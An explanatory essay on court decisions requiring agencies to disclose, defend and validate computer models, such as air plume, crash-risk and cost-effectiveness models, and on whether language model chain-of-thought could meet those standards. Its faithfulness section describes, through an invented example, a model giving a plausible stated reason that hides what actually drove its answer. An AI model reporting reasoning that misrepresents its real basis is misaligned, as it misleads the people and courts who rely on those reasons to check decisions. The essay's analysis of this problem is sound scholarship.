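# What courts have required agencies to explain about their computer models, and whether language model reasoning could meet it

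## Agency models, court review and the written reasoning of language models

Government agencies often have to base decisions on facts nobody can observe, such as how much pollution a new power plant will add to the air of a town downwind. They use computer models to estimate these facts. In the United States, people who object to the resulting decision can sue, and for some fifty years federal judges have had to decide how much an agency must explain about its model for the decision to stand. Agencies have now begun to use language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to a prompt. Unlike a set of equations, a language model can write out reasons for its answer in ordinary prose. It is an open question whether those reasons could meet the requirements that courts developed for the older models.

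### What an agency model is

An agency model is a set of data, assumptions and equations that an agency uses to estimate or predict something it cannot measure directly. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007), a study of modelling at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that direct observation may be inaccessible, infeasible or unethical. For example, an agency cannot measure next year's smog in advance, and it may not give people a pollutant to see how many fall ill.

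The EPA did much of its early work without models. Few existed in the 1970s, and the agency mostly required factories to match what well-run plants in the same industry already achieved, so it didn't need to forecast how clean the air or water would become. But the Clean Air Act of 1970 also set air quality goals, and each state had to show that its plan would cut emissions enough to meet them. The EPA came to judge those plans with models that link emissions to air quality. By 2007, according to the National Research Council, the agency's incomplete inventory described more than 100 models.

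A power plant with one tall chimney makes a simple case. Western University's *Self-study notes* on plumes give an equation for the concentration of a pollutant at ground level, directly downwind:

C = Q / (π × U × σy × σz) × exp(−H² / 2σz²)

Q is the rate at which the plant emits the pollutant, U is the wind speed, and H is the height of the plume's centre line above the ground. σy and σz measure how far the plume has spread sideways and vertically by the time it reaches a given point. Suppose the plant emits 100 grams a second into a wind of 5 metres a second, the plume travels at a height of 100 metres, and over the town it has spread by 130 metres sideways and 50 metres vertically. The equation then gives about 133 micrograms per cubic metre. If the plume's height is 150 metres and nothing else changes, the concentration drops to about 11.

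The emission rate, wind speed and other measurements are the data, the formula is the equation, and the 133 micrograms are the output. The assumptions are harder to spot because they do not appear as symbols. EPA documentation for an older air quality model called AQDM lists some typical ones: the wind is constant and uniform, its speed does not vary with height, and the ground is level between the chimney and the people breathing the air. The last assumption is false for a town behind a ridge, but the error is not visible in the calculation.

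McGarity and Wagner (2003), two law professors at the University of Texas, describe the EPA's models in much the same way in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*. They add that using the data also means assuming that the measurements represent the wider system, were collected by a reliable method and are numerous enough. Because good studies are scarce, the equations often rest on untested theory or on policy judgments, such as the cautious assumption that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose. A disagreement about a model can therefore be a disagreement about policy.

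Current models are more elaborate than the chimney formula but have the same parts. The Transportation Research Board's *AERMOD Modeling System* describes AERMOD, an EPA air model, as a steady-state plume model that can handle hilly terrain, with two companion programs that prepare the weather and terrain data. The EPA explains how the model works in *AERMOD Model Formulation* (2024), which it first issued in 2004 and has revised many times. It reports the evaluation results in a separate document. An engineer for a company that objects to a pollution limit can go through the formulation line by line.

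### How an agency makes a rule and how people challenge it

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Agencies make most binding rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may submit written data, views or arguments. The agency considers these comments and issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). An agency may skip these steps only for good cause.

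Courts have read more detailed requirements into that short text. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that the final rule may not depart so far from the proposal that the people it affects had no real chance to comment, and that the agency must respond adequately to significant comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an EPA air pollution rule on hold because the agency had probably failed to answer one comment adequately.

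The administrative record consists of the data, studies, model runs and comments that were before the agency when it made its decision. A court reviews the decision on that record, much as an appeal court works from the record of the trial, and does not hold a fresh trial on the science.

Courts cannot review every use of a model. A challenger must have suffered a concrete injury, and under the APA the agency's action must be final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. McGarity and Wagner conclude that courts will generally review a model once the agency has issued a rule that relies on it, and seldom otherwise. When the tobacco industry sued over an EPA assessment of the risks of second-hand smoke, a federal appeals court would not review the assessment because it bound nobody. Other governments might well restrict smoking because of it, but that would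 be their own decision. Courts have traditionally not reviewed models that an agency uses only internally, for instance to set priorities.

If the case goes forward, the court usually applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, under which it sets aside agency action that is not reasonable and reasonably explained. The leading decision, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), involved a prediction. Open Casebook's *Judicial Review of Rulemaking and Agency Discretionary Policy Determinations* reproduces the facts from the opinion. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, expecting airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 the manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and drivers could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the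 department's car safety agency, decided it could no longer reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use. It dropped the whole requirement, and insurers sued.

The Supreme Court held that an agency has to look at the relevant data and give a "satisfactory explanation" of what it did, one that rationally connects the facts it found with the choice it made. Pierce (2026) calls this a demanding version of the duty to explain. A rule will normally fail, the Court said, if the agency:

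1. relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
2. entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
3. gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it; or
4. reached a decision so implausible that neither a difference in view nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

All nine justices agreed that the agency was wrong not to consider requiring airbags alone. It had judged airbags effective in 1977, and its objection to detachable belts was no reason to give up on airbags. The Court split five to four on the belts. Surveys showed that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts, but the agency replied that the buyers of those cars were unusual and that the cars had a device that tied the ignition to the belt. The majority left that judgment to the agency's expertise. But it faulted the agency for not addressing the fact that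 an automatic belt, once attached, keeps working until someone detaches it, so the laziness that keeps people from using ordinary belts would help keep automatic belts in use. The agency could act under uncertainty, but it could not justify its decision merely by reciting the words "substantial uncertainty".

Under the same opinion, judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, and they will uphold a poorly written explanation if they can reasonably make out the agency's path. But they may not uphold a decision for a reason that the agency never gave. The Congressional Research Service adds that courts are sometimes especially deferential when an agency makes a scientific or technical prediction, which is what most agency models are for.

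When an agency loses, the court ordinarily strikes the rule down, which is called vacatur. The rule then loses all legal effect, and the agency must start again if it still wants one. The court may instead send the rule back for more work while leaving it in force, which is called remand without vacatur. *Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, traces this practice to the 1970s and to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Judges there weigh the seriousness of the agency's error against the disruption vacatur would cause. Their choice determines whether a company facing a pollution limit must keep complying while the agency repairs its explanation of the model.

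The power of courts to vacate rules is now in dispute. Under the APA, courts shall "set aside" unlawful agency action, and judges have long read this as a power to cancel a rule for everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) recounts a 2022 Supreme Court hearing at which the government argued that a court may only disregard the rule as it applies to the parties in the case. Chief Justice Roberts answered that judges on his old court vacated regulations "five times before breakfast". In 2025 the Supreme Court restricted nationwide injunctions, a separate kind of order with a similar reach, but left vacatur undecided. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the Trump administration has since asked the justices to take up the question in a case that Texas medical providers and others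 brought against a rule on surprise medical bills. A law professor quoted in Raw Story's *Trump’s new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026) says that if the government wins, agencies could keep enforcing an unlawful rule against everyone who had not sued, possibly for years. A successful challenge to a badly explained model would then achieve much less, although agencies would have the same duty to explain their models.

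### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It puts the text so far through a long series of calculations that use billions of stored numbers, called parameters, and the result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. If x is the prompt and y1, y2 and so on are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is a product:

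P(response | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × P(y3 | x, y1, y2) × …

Because language models generate text with some randomness, the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. Developers start with arbitrary parameter values and adjust them over huge amounts of text until the model predicts the next token well. They then adjust the parameters further so that the model gives responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. No one writes a rule during this process for deciding, say, whether a plant has broken its pollution limit.

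A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before or alongside its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, note that writing such steps first has made models much better, especially at mathematics, and that developers reinforce this by rewarding chains that end in a correct answer. Because that reward depends on the answer, it does not test whether the steps describe how the model got there. The steps can still affect the answer, because they become part of the text from which the model calculates what comes next. They also read like a person thinking, with an occasional "wait", and Du and colleagues warn that this makes it tempting to treat them as a record of the actual process.

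Users often do not see the chain of thought itself. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary and withheld the original. The company cited the user's experience and its own competitive position (a rival could train a model on the full text). It also wanted to monitor the raw chain for signs of trouble. It argued that this meant not training the chain on what is acceptable to say, and it did not want to show customers the unfiltered text. An agency that buys access to a model may therefore have only a summary of its reasoning, and some services return only the answer.

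### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what actually produced its answer. It differs from accuracy, which concerns whether the answer is right, and from plausibility, which concerns whether the reasoning sounds convincing. An invented case shows how they come apart:

- **What produced the answer:** a remark in the prompt that the chief engineer thinks the plant broke its limit; the pollution readings, also in the prompt, made no difference.
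- **The answer:** the plant broke its limit, which is correct.
- **The written reason:** the readings average more than the limit.

The answer is accurate, and the stated reason is plausible and describes the readings correctly. But the reason is unfaithful, because the model was following the engineer and would have given the same answer whatever the readings were. At the next plant, where the engineer is mistaken, the model may give a wrong answer with an equally plausible explanation. A response that said "I followed the engineer" and got the answer wrong would be faithful but inaccurate. Experiments have shown that language models sometimes write unfaithful reasoning, and a reader who has only the text cannot easily tell when.

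The chimney equation is the calculation that produced the 133 micrograms. Anyone with the same inputs can work through it and get the same number, and an objector who doubts the plume height can change it and see how much the result moves. The documentation may contain a mistake or lag behind the program, but running the program will expose the difference. A language model, by contrast, produces its answer by arithmetic on its parameters, and its written reasons are a further output of that arithmetic. Reasons it writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer, while reasons it writes beforehand may have done so, to a degree that someone has to find out by experiment.

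A plume model's documentation lets an outsider both reproduce the result and dispute the model's assumptions, such as those about the wind. Publishing a language model's parameters would let an outsider rerun it, but a commenter could not find assumptions to dispute among the billions of numbers. The commenter could dispute assumptions in the model's written reasons, but nothing in the way the system works guarantees that those reasons match how the parameters produced the result.

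## Court decisions on disclosing and defending a model's assumptions

Commenters cannot dispute an assumption unless they know the agency made it, so courts reviewing the older models have focused on what the agency showed the public and how it answered objections. Most of the leading American decisions come from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., known as the D.C. Circuit.

### Conditions for relying on a complex model

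In 1979 the EPA limited the sulphur dioxide that new coal-fired power plants could release. Plants generally had to remove 90% of the gas, but those with emissions below a set level could remove as little as 70%. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted a uniform 90% standard. The EPA defended its sliding scale with an economic model of the power industry's emissions, costs and fuel use in 1995. It forecast national emissions of about 20.6 million tons under either standard. The sliding scale would cost $3.6 billion a year more than the old rules, and the uniform standard would cost $4.1 billion more.

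The Sierra Club objected to what it called the "perverse hypothesis" that weaker controls could do as much good as strict ones. That result depended on the assumption that utilities pick the cheapest option when the risks are equal. Strict controls make new plants expensive to build and run, so such utilities would keep their old plants going longer. The new standard did not cover the old plants, which were dirtier, and their extra pollution would cancel out the gains from the new ones.

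In the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the judges upheld the rule, though they had no great faith in the model. They described such models as "at best imperfect and subject to manipulation", and noted that a slight adjustment to a key assumption can change the results drastically. But Congress had asked the EPA for a huge amount of economic analysis, and the judges thought a computer model was often essential for it. They named the safeguards that make such a model acceptable:

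1. the agency exposes the model's assumptions and data to the public;
2. it accepts and considers comments on them;
3. it admits uncertainty where uncertainty exists; and
4. responsibility for the policy decision stays with the agency and not the computer.

The EPA had described the model and its key assumptions in the proposed rule, warned that the results were sensitive to a few of them, and invited comments. In the final rule it discussed the main comments and the changes it had made. After the rule came out, the Sierra Club petitioned the agency to reconsider, arguing that it had assumed oil prices that were too low and too much growth in nuclear power. The EPA reran the model with the group's assumptions. Higher oil prices alone made little difference, but with both changes the uniform standard led to lower emissions than the sliding scale for the first time, by 100,000 tons. The extra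 reduction would cost $1.8 billion, or $18,000 a ton, whereas in the original forecast the average cost of removing a ton was under $1,400 with either standard, and the EPA kept the sliding scale.

The rerun illustrates the fourth condition. The new output supported the Sierra Club's position on emissions, and the agency gave cost as its own reason for deciding the other way. The judges wrote that they could hardly think of an alternative to the model's assumption about utilities.

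### The duty to defend a key assumption

In *Sierra Club*, the court also required agencies to explain the assumptions and methodology behind their models and to provide a "complete analytic defense" by answering each objection with reasons. The judges took that phrase from a 1977 decision about economic modelling at the Federal Power Commission, and later courts have repeated the *Sierra Club* wording.

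Two years later the same court had to decide what an agency must explain about its model when nobody has objected in time. The EPA had ordered small refineries to cut the lead in their leaded petrol to 1.10 grams a gallon. Lead is a cheap way to raise octane, and replacing it requires costly equipment. To predict whether small refineries could comply, the EPA's contractor, Sobotka, used a Department of Energy model that treated all of them as one refinery with average equipment and costs, so it didn't account for individual refineries that lacked the equipment. The model in effect assumed that these refineries could buy unlimited high-octane ingredients from better-equipped ones with no transaction costs. Sobotka acknowledged that this overstated what small refineries could do.

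A group representing 13 small refiners challenged this averaging in court. The EPA replied that the refiners could no longer object, because it had published the method early and they had not directly criticised it during the comment period. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983), the D.C. Circuit accepted that argument only for technical objections. Treating every small refinery as part of one big one was a vital assumption, and the court held that an agency must justify such an assumption even if no one objects to it.

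The EPA won because the record contained evidence that refineries would trade. Many already bought and sold ingredients. Sobotka had noted that 17 small refineries lacked an important piece of equipment for raising octane, and that without ingredients from elsewhere they probably could not have made saleable petrol even with three or four grams of lead. The rule also let refineries with lead to spare sell credits to others, and the EPA had seen similar markets develop under earlier programmes. The judges said they would look for signs that an agency knows its model's limits, but would reverse only if the model was so oversimplified that the conclusions drawn from it were unreasonable.

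Under *Small Refiner*, an agency has to identify its own most important assumptions without waiting for a commenter to point them out. This is manageable for a model made of equations, since someone chose to average the refineries and could disclose that choice.

### Disclosure that came too late

In the rulemaking challenged in *Small Refiner*, the EPA added several of Sobotka's studies to the public file on the last two days of the comment period, and more of them two days before it issued the final rule. The D.C. Circuit called this "highly improper" but upheld the 1.10-gram standard. It said that a challenger must specify which parts of the late documents it disputes and how it would have responded to them. The EPA had made a similar mistake in a rule on metal smelters. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1982), the court in *Kennecott v. EPA* held that the agency should have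 allowed comment on its economic forecast data before finishing that rule, and that letting companies petition for reconsideration afterwards was not an adequate substitute.

The EPA lost more heavily over a model it regarded as settled. In 1981 McLouth Steel asked the agency to take sludge from its plant in Trenton, Michigan, off the list of hazardous wastes. The EPA assessed the sludge with its "vertical and horizontal spread" model, which estimates how diluted the poisons seeping from a given amount of waste will be when groundwater carries them to a well. The model used cautious assumptions instead of the site's actual conditions. It predicted significant lead and cadmium contamination, and the EPA refused the request in 1986.

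In *McLouth Steel Products Corporation v. Thomas* (1988), McLouth argued before the D.C. Circuit that the EPA's model was a binding rule that the agency had never put through notice and comment. The EPA answered that the model was a non-binding policy and one tool among many. The court gave little weight to this label and examined how the agency had used the model. In about 100 final decisions, the EPA had rejected the model's prediction four times, three of them because of faulty input data. The fourth time, it granted the request on condition that the applicant test every batch of waste with the same model. The EPA had never reconsidered the model's equations, and it had told another steel company that it would not consider criticisms of them. The court concluded that the model was a rule.

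The court also rejected the EPA's argument that it had given notice in 1985. The summary at the top of that notice mentioned only six companies' petitions about their own wastes. The model appeared further down, under a subheading about the agency's "approach", with the details in an appendix. The court held that an agency may not introduce a rule in this "crabwise fashion". The EPA had answered most of McLouth's comments on the model, but the judges thought it had already made up its mind. Because the agency had completely failed to follow the procedure, McLouth did not have to show that its comments would have made a difference.

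The court sent the case back and gave the EPA a choice. The agency could put the model through notice and comment and then apply it as a rule, or it could keep the model as a policy, but would then have to stay open to every challenge to the model in each case. An agency that calls a model advisory but hardly ever departs from it may therefore have to give the public a chance to comment.

### The crash-risk model for truck drivers

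In 2005 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) issued a rule on truck drivers' working hours. It let long-haul drivers drive for 11 hours a day, where the limit had long been 10, and restart their weekly limit after 34 hours off duty. The D.C. Circuit had struck down a nearly identical rule the year before. Among other things, the judges had doubted a crash model that assumed ten hours of driving was no more tiring than ten hours of rest. The agency responded by adding the effect of time at the wheel to the model.

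The agency commissioned a study based on a national database of more than 50,000 truck accidents. For each hour of driving, the study gave the percentage of fatal truck crashes in which the driver was fatigued. The figure was below 1% in the first hour, 4.4% in the tenth and 9.6% in the eleventh, which was the hour that the rule added. For the thirteenth and later hours combined, it was 25%.

The agency did not put these percentages into its model. It worked as follows:

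1. It plotted the 25% figure at hour 17, although the study had reported it for "13+" hours.
2. It fitted a smooth cubic curve to all the points.
3. It read a new risk for each hour off the curve.
4. It divided each of these risks by the average for the first 11 hours.

The eleventh hour now came out only 30% riskier than the tenth, mainly because of where the agency put the last point. With the 25% figure at hour 17 instead of hour 13, the curve rises more slowly and passes well below the measured 9.6% at hour 11. When Public Citizen, a consumer group that challenged the rule, redrew the curve with the point at hour 13, the result at hour 11 was close to the measured figure. Dividing every hour's risk by the same average did not change the ratio between any two hours, but including the risky eleventh hour in that average raised it and so made all the results smaller.

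In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007), the D.C. Circuit struck down both the 11-hour limit and the 34-hour restart. FMCSA had published its method only with the final rule, too late for anyone to comment. It argued that the model was an update of one the public had already seen. The judges accepted that an agency may add new data to a known method without asking for comments again, but they found that the driving-time calculation was new. Even if people expected the agency to account for driving time, they could not have guessed that it would use a point at hour 17. Public Citizen had to show that the late disclosure had harmed it, and its criticisms of the curve were enough to do so.

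The court also found that FMCSA had not explained the model even when it published it. The agency gave no reason, in the rule or the supporting analysis, for choosing hour 17 or for dividing by the 11-hour average. At the hearing and in a later letter, its lawyer said the agency chose hour 17 because drivers in crashes after the twelfth hour had been driving for about 17 hours on average. That may well have been a sensible basis, but the court would not consider it because the agency had put neither the calculation nor the data behind it in the record. The judges did not say whether the statistics were sound.

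The model also did not account for the fatigue that builds up over a longer week, even though the restart provision could allow another 17 hours of driving in a seven-day week. FMCSA did not explain this omission. The agency did run a sensitivity test, which found the 11-hour limit still worth its cost if the eleventh hour was more dangerous than the model assumed. But the agency never argued that the test allowed for enough extra risk to make up for the two steps Public Citizen criticised.

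The truckers' association that gave the case its name lost its own challenge to other parts of the rule. It argued that the 14-hour limit on the working day discouraged naps because drivers could no longer extend the limit by taking breaks. FMCSA had acknowledged drivers' comments making this point. It had also cited a survey in which the vast majority of drivers did not use all 14 hours, and explained that the limit kept the most tired drivers off the road. The judges accepted this explanation. They applied the same deferential standard throughout the case, and upheld the provisions for which the agency had given its reasons.

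An agency that loses because of a poor explanation can often reach the same result with a better one. Public Citizen's victory, for example, did not shorten drivers' hours. The court delayed the effect of its decision until late December 2007, and FMCSA brought back the 34-hour restart that month in an interim rule. FMCSA (2008) then made the interim provisions final.

### Access to a working copy of the model

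These American cases were all disputes over documents. In an English case, the question was whether objectors must also be able to run the model. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advised the public health service on which treatments were worth their cost, had restricted access to three drugs for Alzheimer's disease based on a cost-effectiveness model. It gave the companies it consulted a read-only version, so they could not change an input and see how the result changed. This would hardly matter with the chimney formula, but in a model with many linked calculations, it is hard to tell from reading alone which assumptions most affect the result.

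Eisai, a drug company, sued NICE. According to LAG's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, it won in the High Court on a point of discrimination law but failed to show that the consultation was unfair. The Court of Appeal disagreed about the consultation. According to a summary of the decision reproduced in Inner Temple Library's *Regina (Eisai Ltd) v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008), fairness required NICE to release a "fully executable version" of the model, because without one the companies were at a significant disadvantage in challenging the model's reliability. The court also held, according to LAG, that administrative difficulty should not usually outweigh what fairness requires.

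BioCentury's *Eisai, Pfizer neurology news* (2008) reported that NICE's chief executive, Andrew Dillon, said the ruling would make some appraisals more complex. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, refused to hear NICE's appeal, and NICE then accepted that it must give consultees executable models on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*.

*Eisai* rests on English principles of fair consultation and does not bind American agencies, but it lets objectors run the model themselves. In *Sierra Club*, the Sierra Club had to persuade the EPA to rerun its model with different oil prices. A company with an executable copy can try any price and show the agency which combination of assumptions changes the answer. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be access to the same version of the model and to the agency's prompt, so that an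 objector could change one fact and compare the answers over several runs.

A Dutch case concerned software that people had to use to get a permit. Under a national programme that began in July 2015, the government let new projects such as livestock barns and roads use up part of the decline it expected in nitrogen falling on nature reserves. Applicants calculated their share with the software, called AERIUS. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, which took over managing AERIUS, examined it and reported that it worked correctly, with no unexplained differences from the institute's other air quality systems.

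This did not settle the matter for the country's highest general administrative court. In a ruling of 17 May, the Raad van State (2017) held that the ministers responsible must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind two figures: how far nitrogen deposition would fall, and how much room that left for new projects. They must do so in full, in good time and without waiting for a request, so that outsiders can assess and dispute them. This duty is wider than the one NICE accepted, since NICE had to release its models only when someone asked. In *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, Benhadi (2019) draws attention to what the ruling requires of partly automated decisions, which he thought legal writers had wrongly overlooked. The Dutch court suspended the cases without finally deciding them and put questions to the EU Court of Justice, which replied in November 2018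 (Raad van State, 2019).

### Why agencies lose, and which models never reach a court

McGarity and Wagner reviewed some thirty years of challenges to EPA models. They found that when a challenge succeeded, the agency had almost always given a vague, unhelpful answer to a plausible and well-documented criticism. When the dispute was only between rival experts, courts usually deferred to the agency. If nobody had criticised the model during the comment period, courts were likely to uphold it.

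Their cases include good and bad answers to similar questions. When industry groups attacked the EPA's water quality guidance for the Great Lakes, the agency defended one disputed fish study, adopted a newer study that industry preferred for the cancer risk of a group of industrial chemicals, and asked to reconsider one figure after its opponents found an arithmetical mistake. It had also explained how it chose its statistical confidence level. The court accepted all of this. In the second-hand smoke case, by contrast, a trial judge found that the EPA had not properly explained why it left some studies out, or why it had used a 90% confidence level where 95% was usual. The judge suspected the agency of picking studies to suit its conclusion. (The appeals court later overturned this decision on other grounds.)

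McGarity and Wagner draw practical advice from the cases that is close to the *Sierra Club* conditions. They recommend that an agency describe the model, identify its assumptions, explain why those assumptions hold in the case at hand and ask for comments on them. The EPA did much the same with the air model in *Chemical Manufacturers v. EPA*, where the court praised its disclosure of the model.

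McGarity and Wagner also found that candour can be risky. A few courts have demanded far more scientific support for an assumption than anyone could supply, which in effect punishes an agency for being open about uncertainty. The EPA has sometimes responded by hiding the weaknesses of its data and models, and has then lost before more typical judges because it had left important features unexplained. McGarity and Wagner think that agencies should disclose the uncertainty anyway and justify their assumptions by citing the policy in the statute, such as an instruction to err on the side of public health. That seems the better choice for an agency because they consider the extreme rulings rare, although an agency that discloses uncertainty could still lose before judges who demand that much support.

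The survey covers only models that predict something about the natural world, almost all of them EPA models. It leaves out challenges to economic models and cost-benefit analyses, and it predates the truck drivers' case, which fits the pattern well but is only one case.

These cases also cover only models that someone challenged in court. Purely internal models seldom reach court, and a badly explained model may escape challenge because the people it affects never notice it or cannot pay for lawyers and experts. The opinions therefore don't show how many agency models would meet the courts' demands or how often agencies ignore those demands. They also don't show whether better disclosure makes predictions more accurate, because judges rule on the record the agency had when it decided. When the D.C. Circuit approved the EPA's forecast of the 1995 power industry in 1981, nobody could check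 the forecast against the actual industry for another 14 years.

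## Court decisions on validation, fit and the limits of a model

An agency can disclose every assumption in its model and still lose in court if the model does not fit the situation it is applied to. One way to test the fit is validation, which means checking the model's outputs against observations or independent judgments that were not used to build it. Courts have usually asked how strong the evidence of a mismatch was and how the agency answered it, but they have not required validation of every model.

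### An untested air model on Lake Erie

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, came closest to requiring validation. Its case concerned the Eastlake and Avon Lake power plants near Cleveland, where the air contained more sulphur dioxide than national standards allowed. In 1976 the EPA used a computer model called Urban RAM to limit the plants to 1.43 and 1.15 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million BTU of heat from the fuel they burned. The plants' owner compared the model's predictions with air monitor readings, and the predictions were much too high. The EPA agreed, switched to a model called CRSTER, and in 1980 raised the limits to 5.65 pounds for Eastlake and 4.1 or 4.65 for Avon Lake, depending on the fuel.

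The new limits were about four times the old ones. The EPA had suspended the old limits before they took effect, so the plants would still have had to cut their actual emissions. But several states and a lung association argued that the new limits would leave the air too dirty.

CRSTER is the same kind of model as the chimney formula and simplifies the wind in similar ways. It uses a year of weather data to predict concentrations at 180 points around a plant. The EPA had compared its predictions with measurements at four other power plants, one on Cape Cod Bay and three in southern Ohio, and the user's manual described it as "generally accurate within a factor of 2". A prediction of 0.10 parts per million could therefore mean an actual concentration anywhere from 0.05 to 0.20, which could be below or above the daily standard of 0.14. A place was allowed to exceed that standard once a year,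 so compliance depended on its second-highest day. In the four tests, CRSTER consistently predicted too little pollution for that day.

In the Sixth Circuit's *Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1986), which is unrelated to the Supreme Court's 2024 case of the same name, the judges held that the EPA had acted arbitrarily. They gave several reasons:

- The results at the four other plants were unimpressive and varied with local conditions.
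- All sides seemed to agree that Lake Erie significantly affects how the plume spreads, but nobody had measured the effect.
- The EPA's own 1978 guideline encouraged the use of measurements to validate air models.
- The same court had told the EPA in 1978 to fix the monitoring provisions in its Ohio plan, and the agency still had not done so.

The EPA had stopped using Urban RAM because of a test at these two plants, but nobody had tested its replacement there. A test would have taken at least a year.

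One of the three judges withheld his view on this point until the parties had proposed a way to test the model. In August 1986 the Sixth Circuit reaffirmed its decision and sent the case back to the EPA. It criticized the EPA for allowing "400% more" sulphur dioxide without any testing at the site. (Four times as much is an increase of about 300%.) But it said it was not requiring every model to be validated at every site.

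McGarity and Wagner call the case infamous and "arguably aberrational". The Sixth Circuit acknowledged that another appeals court had upheld EPA models without such tests. The facts were also unusually bad for the agency, which had greatly relaxed a limit and not complied with an earlier order. The decision is therefore weak support for a general duty to validate. It better supports a narrower duty to test a model when the agency has reason to think local conditions will make it inaccurate.

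### A gas model for a solid chemical

The D.C. Circuit has asked for less than the Sixth Circuit, but the EPA lost there too over a model that plainly did not fit. Congress had listed 189 hazardous air pollutants, and the EPA had to decide which were "high risk". Factories that cut their emissions early could put off complying with stricter rules for six years. They could make up for a small cut in one pollutant with a larger cut in another, but if the first pollutant was high risk, extra cuts in ordinary pollutants counted for only a tenth as much.

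The EPA put methylene diphenyl diisocyanate (MDI) on the high-risk list. Manufacturers use MDI to make polyurethane foam for upholstery and insulation. The agency's method had three steps:

1. It used a model to predict the concentration of an imaginary gas near a typical factory. The factory released ten tons a year at 20°C from a single 10-metre chimney. The result was 5.02 micrograms per cubic metre, and the EPA used it for all 189 pollutants.
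2. It took from its database the highest concentration that a person could breathe for 70 years without harm, estimated from animal studies. For MDI this was 0.05 micrograms.
3. It listed the pollutant if the predicted concentration was at least ten times the safe one. For MDI it was about a hundred times.

The EPA had first proposed a "reality check", under which it would list a pollutant only if at least one factory reported emitting more than ten tons of it a year. It dropped this check from the final rule because only large factories reported their emissions. It then dismissed as irrelevant the industry's evidence that no factory emitted that much MDI.

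The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994) depended on the physical properties of MDI, which is a solid at 20°C, seldom evaporates and usually spreads as fine particles. The EPA did not dispute this evidence but replied that factories probably released MDI at higher temperatures, so that it would behave like a gas, although the record showed that MDI is still solid at 37°C. When the industry said that the particles would settle quickly, the agency answered only that it "still believes" the model was appropriate.

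The judges allowed for unrealistic assumptions. They wrote that a model is supposed to simplify, that the usual test is whether its results are useful, and that an agency need not justify it afresh for every chemical. But they required a rational relationship between the model and the known behaviour of the thing it is applied to. As an example, they described someone who assumes that a fish comes from the sea and so predicts that it will die in an aquarium without salt water. If the fish turns out to come from a lake, they wrote, it would be "wrongheaded in the extreme" to stick to the assumption.

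The court also said that the more inflexibly an agency applied its model, the more closely the court would review the agency's answers. The EPA had applied this model to all 189 pollutants, with nothing to replace the reality check.

The court rejected a different objection to the same model. The industry said MDI escapes from many points around a factory, whereas the model assumed a single chimney. The EPA admitted that this assumption generally makes the predicted concentration too high. But most factories release most of these pollutants from a single point, and the industry had produced no specific evidence that MDI was different.

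The judges struck down the listing of MDI. Their second reason was that the only harm the EPA had relied on was nasal irritation in rats, which was nothing like the serious illnesses the agency had said it was looking for.

### The leaching test and the application niche

Modellers call the conditions for which a model was designed to be useful its "application niche". McGarity and Wagner use the term to explain why the EPA lost cases like the one about MDI, and several about the TCLP, a laboratory test for hazardous waste. The test estimates what would seep out of waste in a badly managed municipal landfill, where the waste would come into contact with acidic liquid. It is a simple predictive model, although it doesn't require a computer.

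In *Edison Electric Institute v. EPA* (1993), industry objected to using the test on mineral wastes. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the waste statute allowed the EPA to assume the worst case. The agency did not have to show that companies typically put mineral waste in municipal landfills, but it needed some evidence that this could plausibly happen, or that the waste was exposed to similar conditions elsewhere. The EPA had offered no evidence that mineral waste ever touched an acidic liquid.

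The EPA lost again in *Columbia Falls Aluminum Co. v. EPA* (1998). It had used the test to set a treatment standard for spent potliner, a waste from aluminium smelting. The only disposal site for this waste was a landfill that took nothing else and differed chemically from a municipal one. According to McGarity and Wagner, the agency lost mainly because it failed to answer comments about this difference.

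By the time of *Association of Battery Recyclers v. EPA* (2000), the agency had collected evidence that some mineral waste ended up in municipal landfills. The court found this evidence sufficient, although it was thin because it came from eyewitnesses who could not document what the waste contained or who had handled it. But the court rejected the use of the test on waste from old manufactured gas plants. Nobody had produced such waste for more than 40 years, so it would need disposal only when someone cleaned up an old site, and the EPA had no concrete evidence that any of it was going into municipal landfills.

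An agency can therefore satisfy the rational-relationship test with fairly weak evidence, as long as it concerns the particular waste. A general argument that the model is cautious was enough to justify the worst-case assumption, but it did not show that the assumption applied to mineral waste or potliner.

### Forecasts of electricity growth

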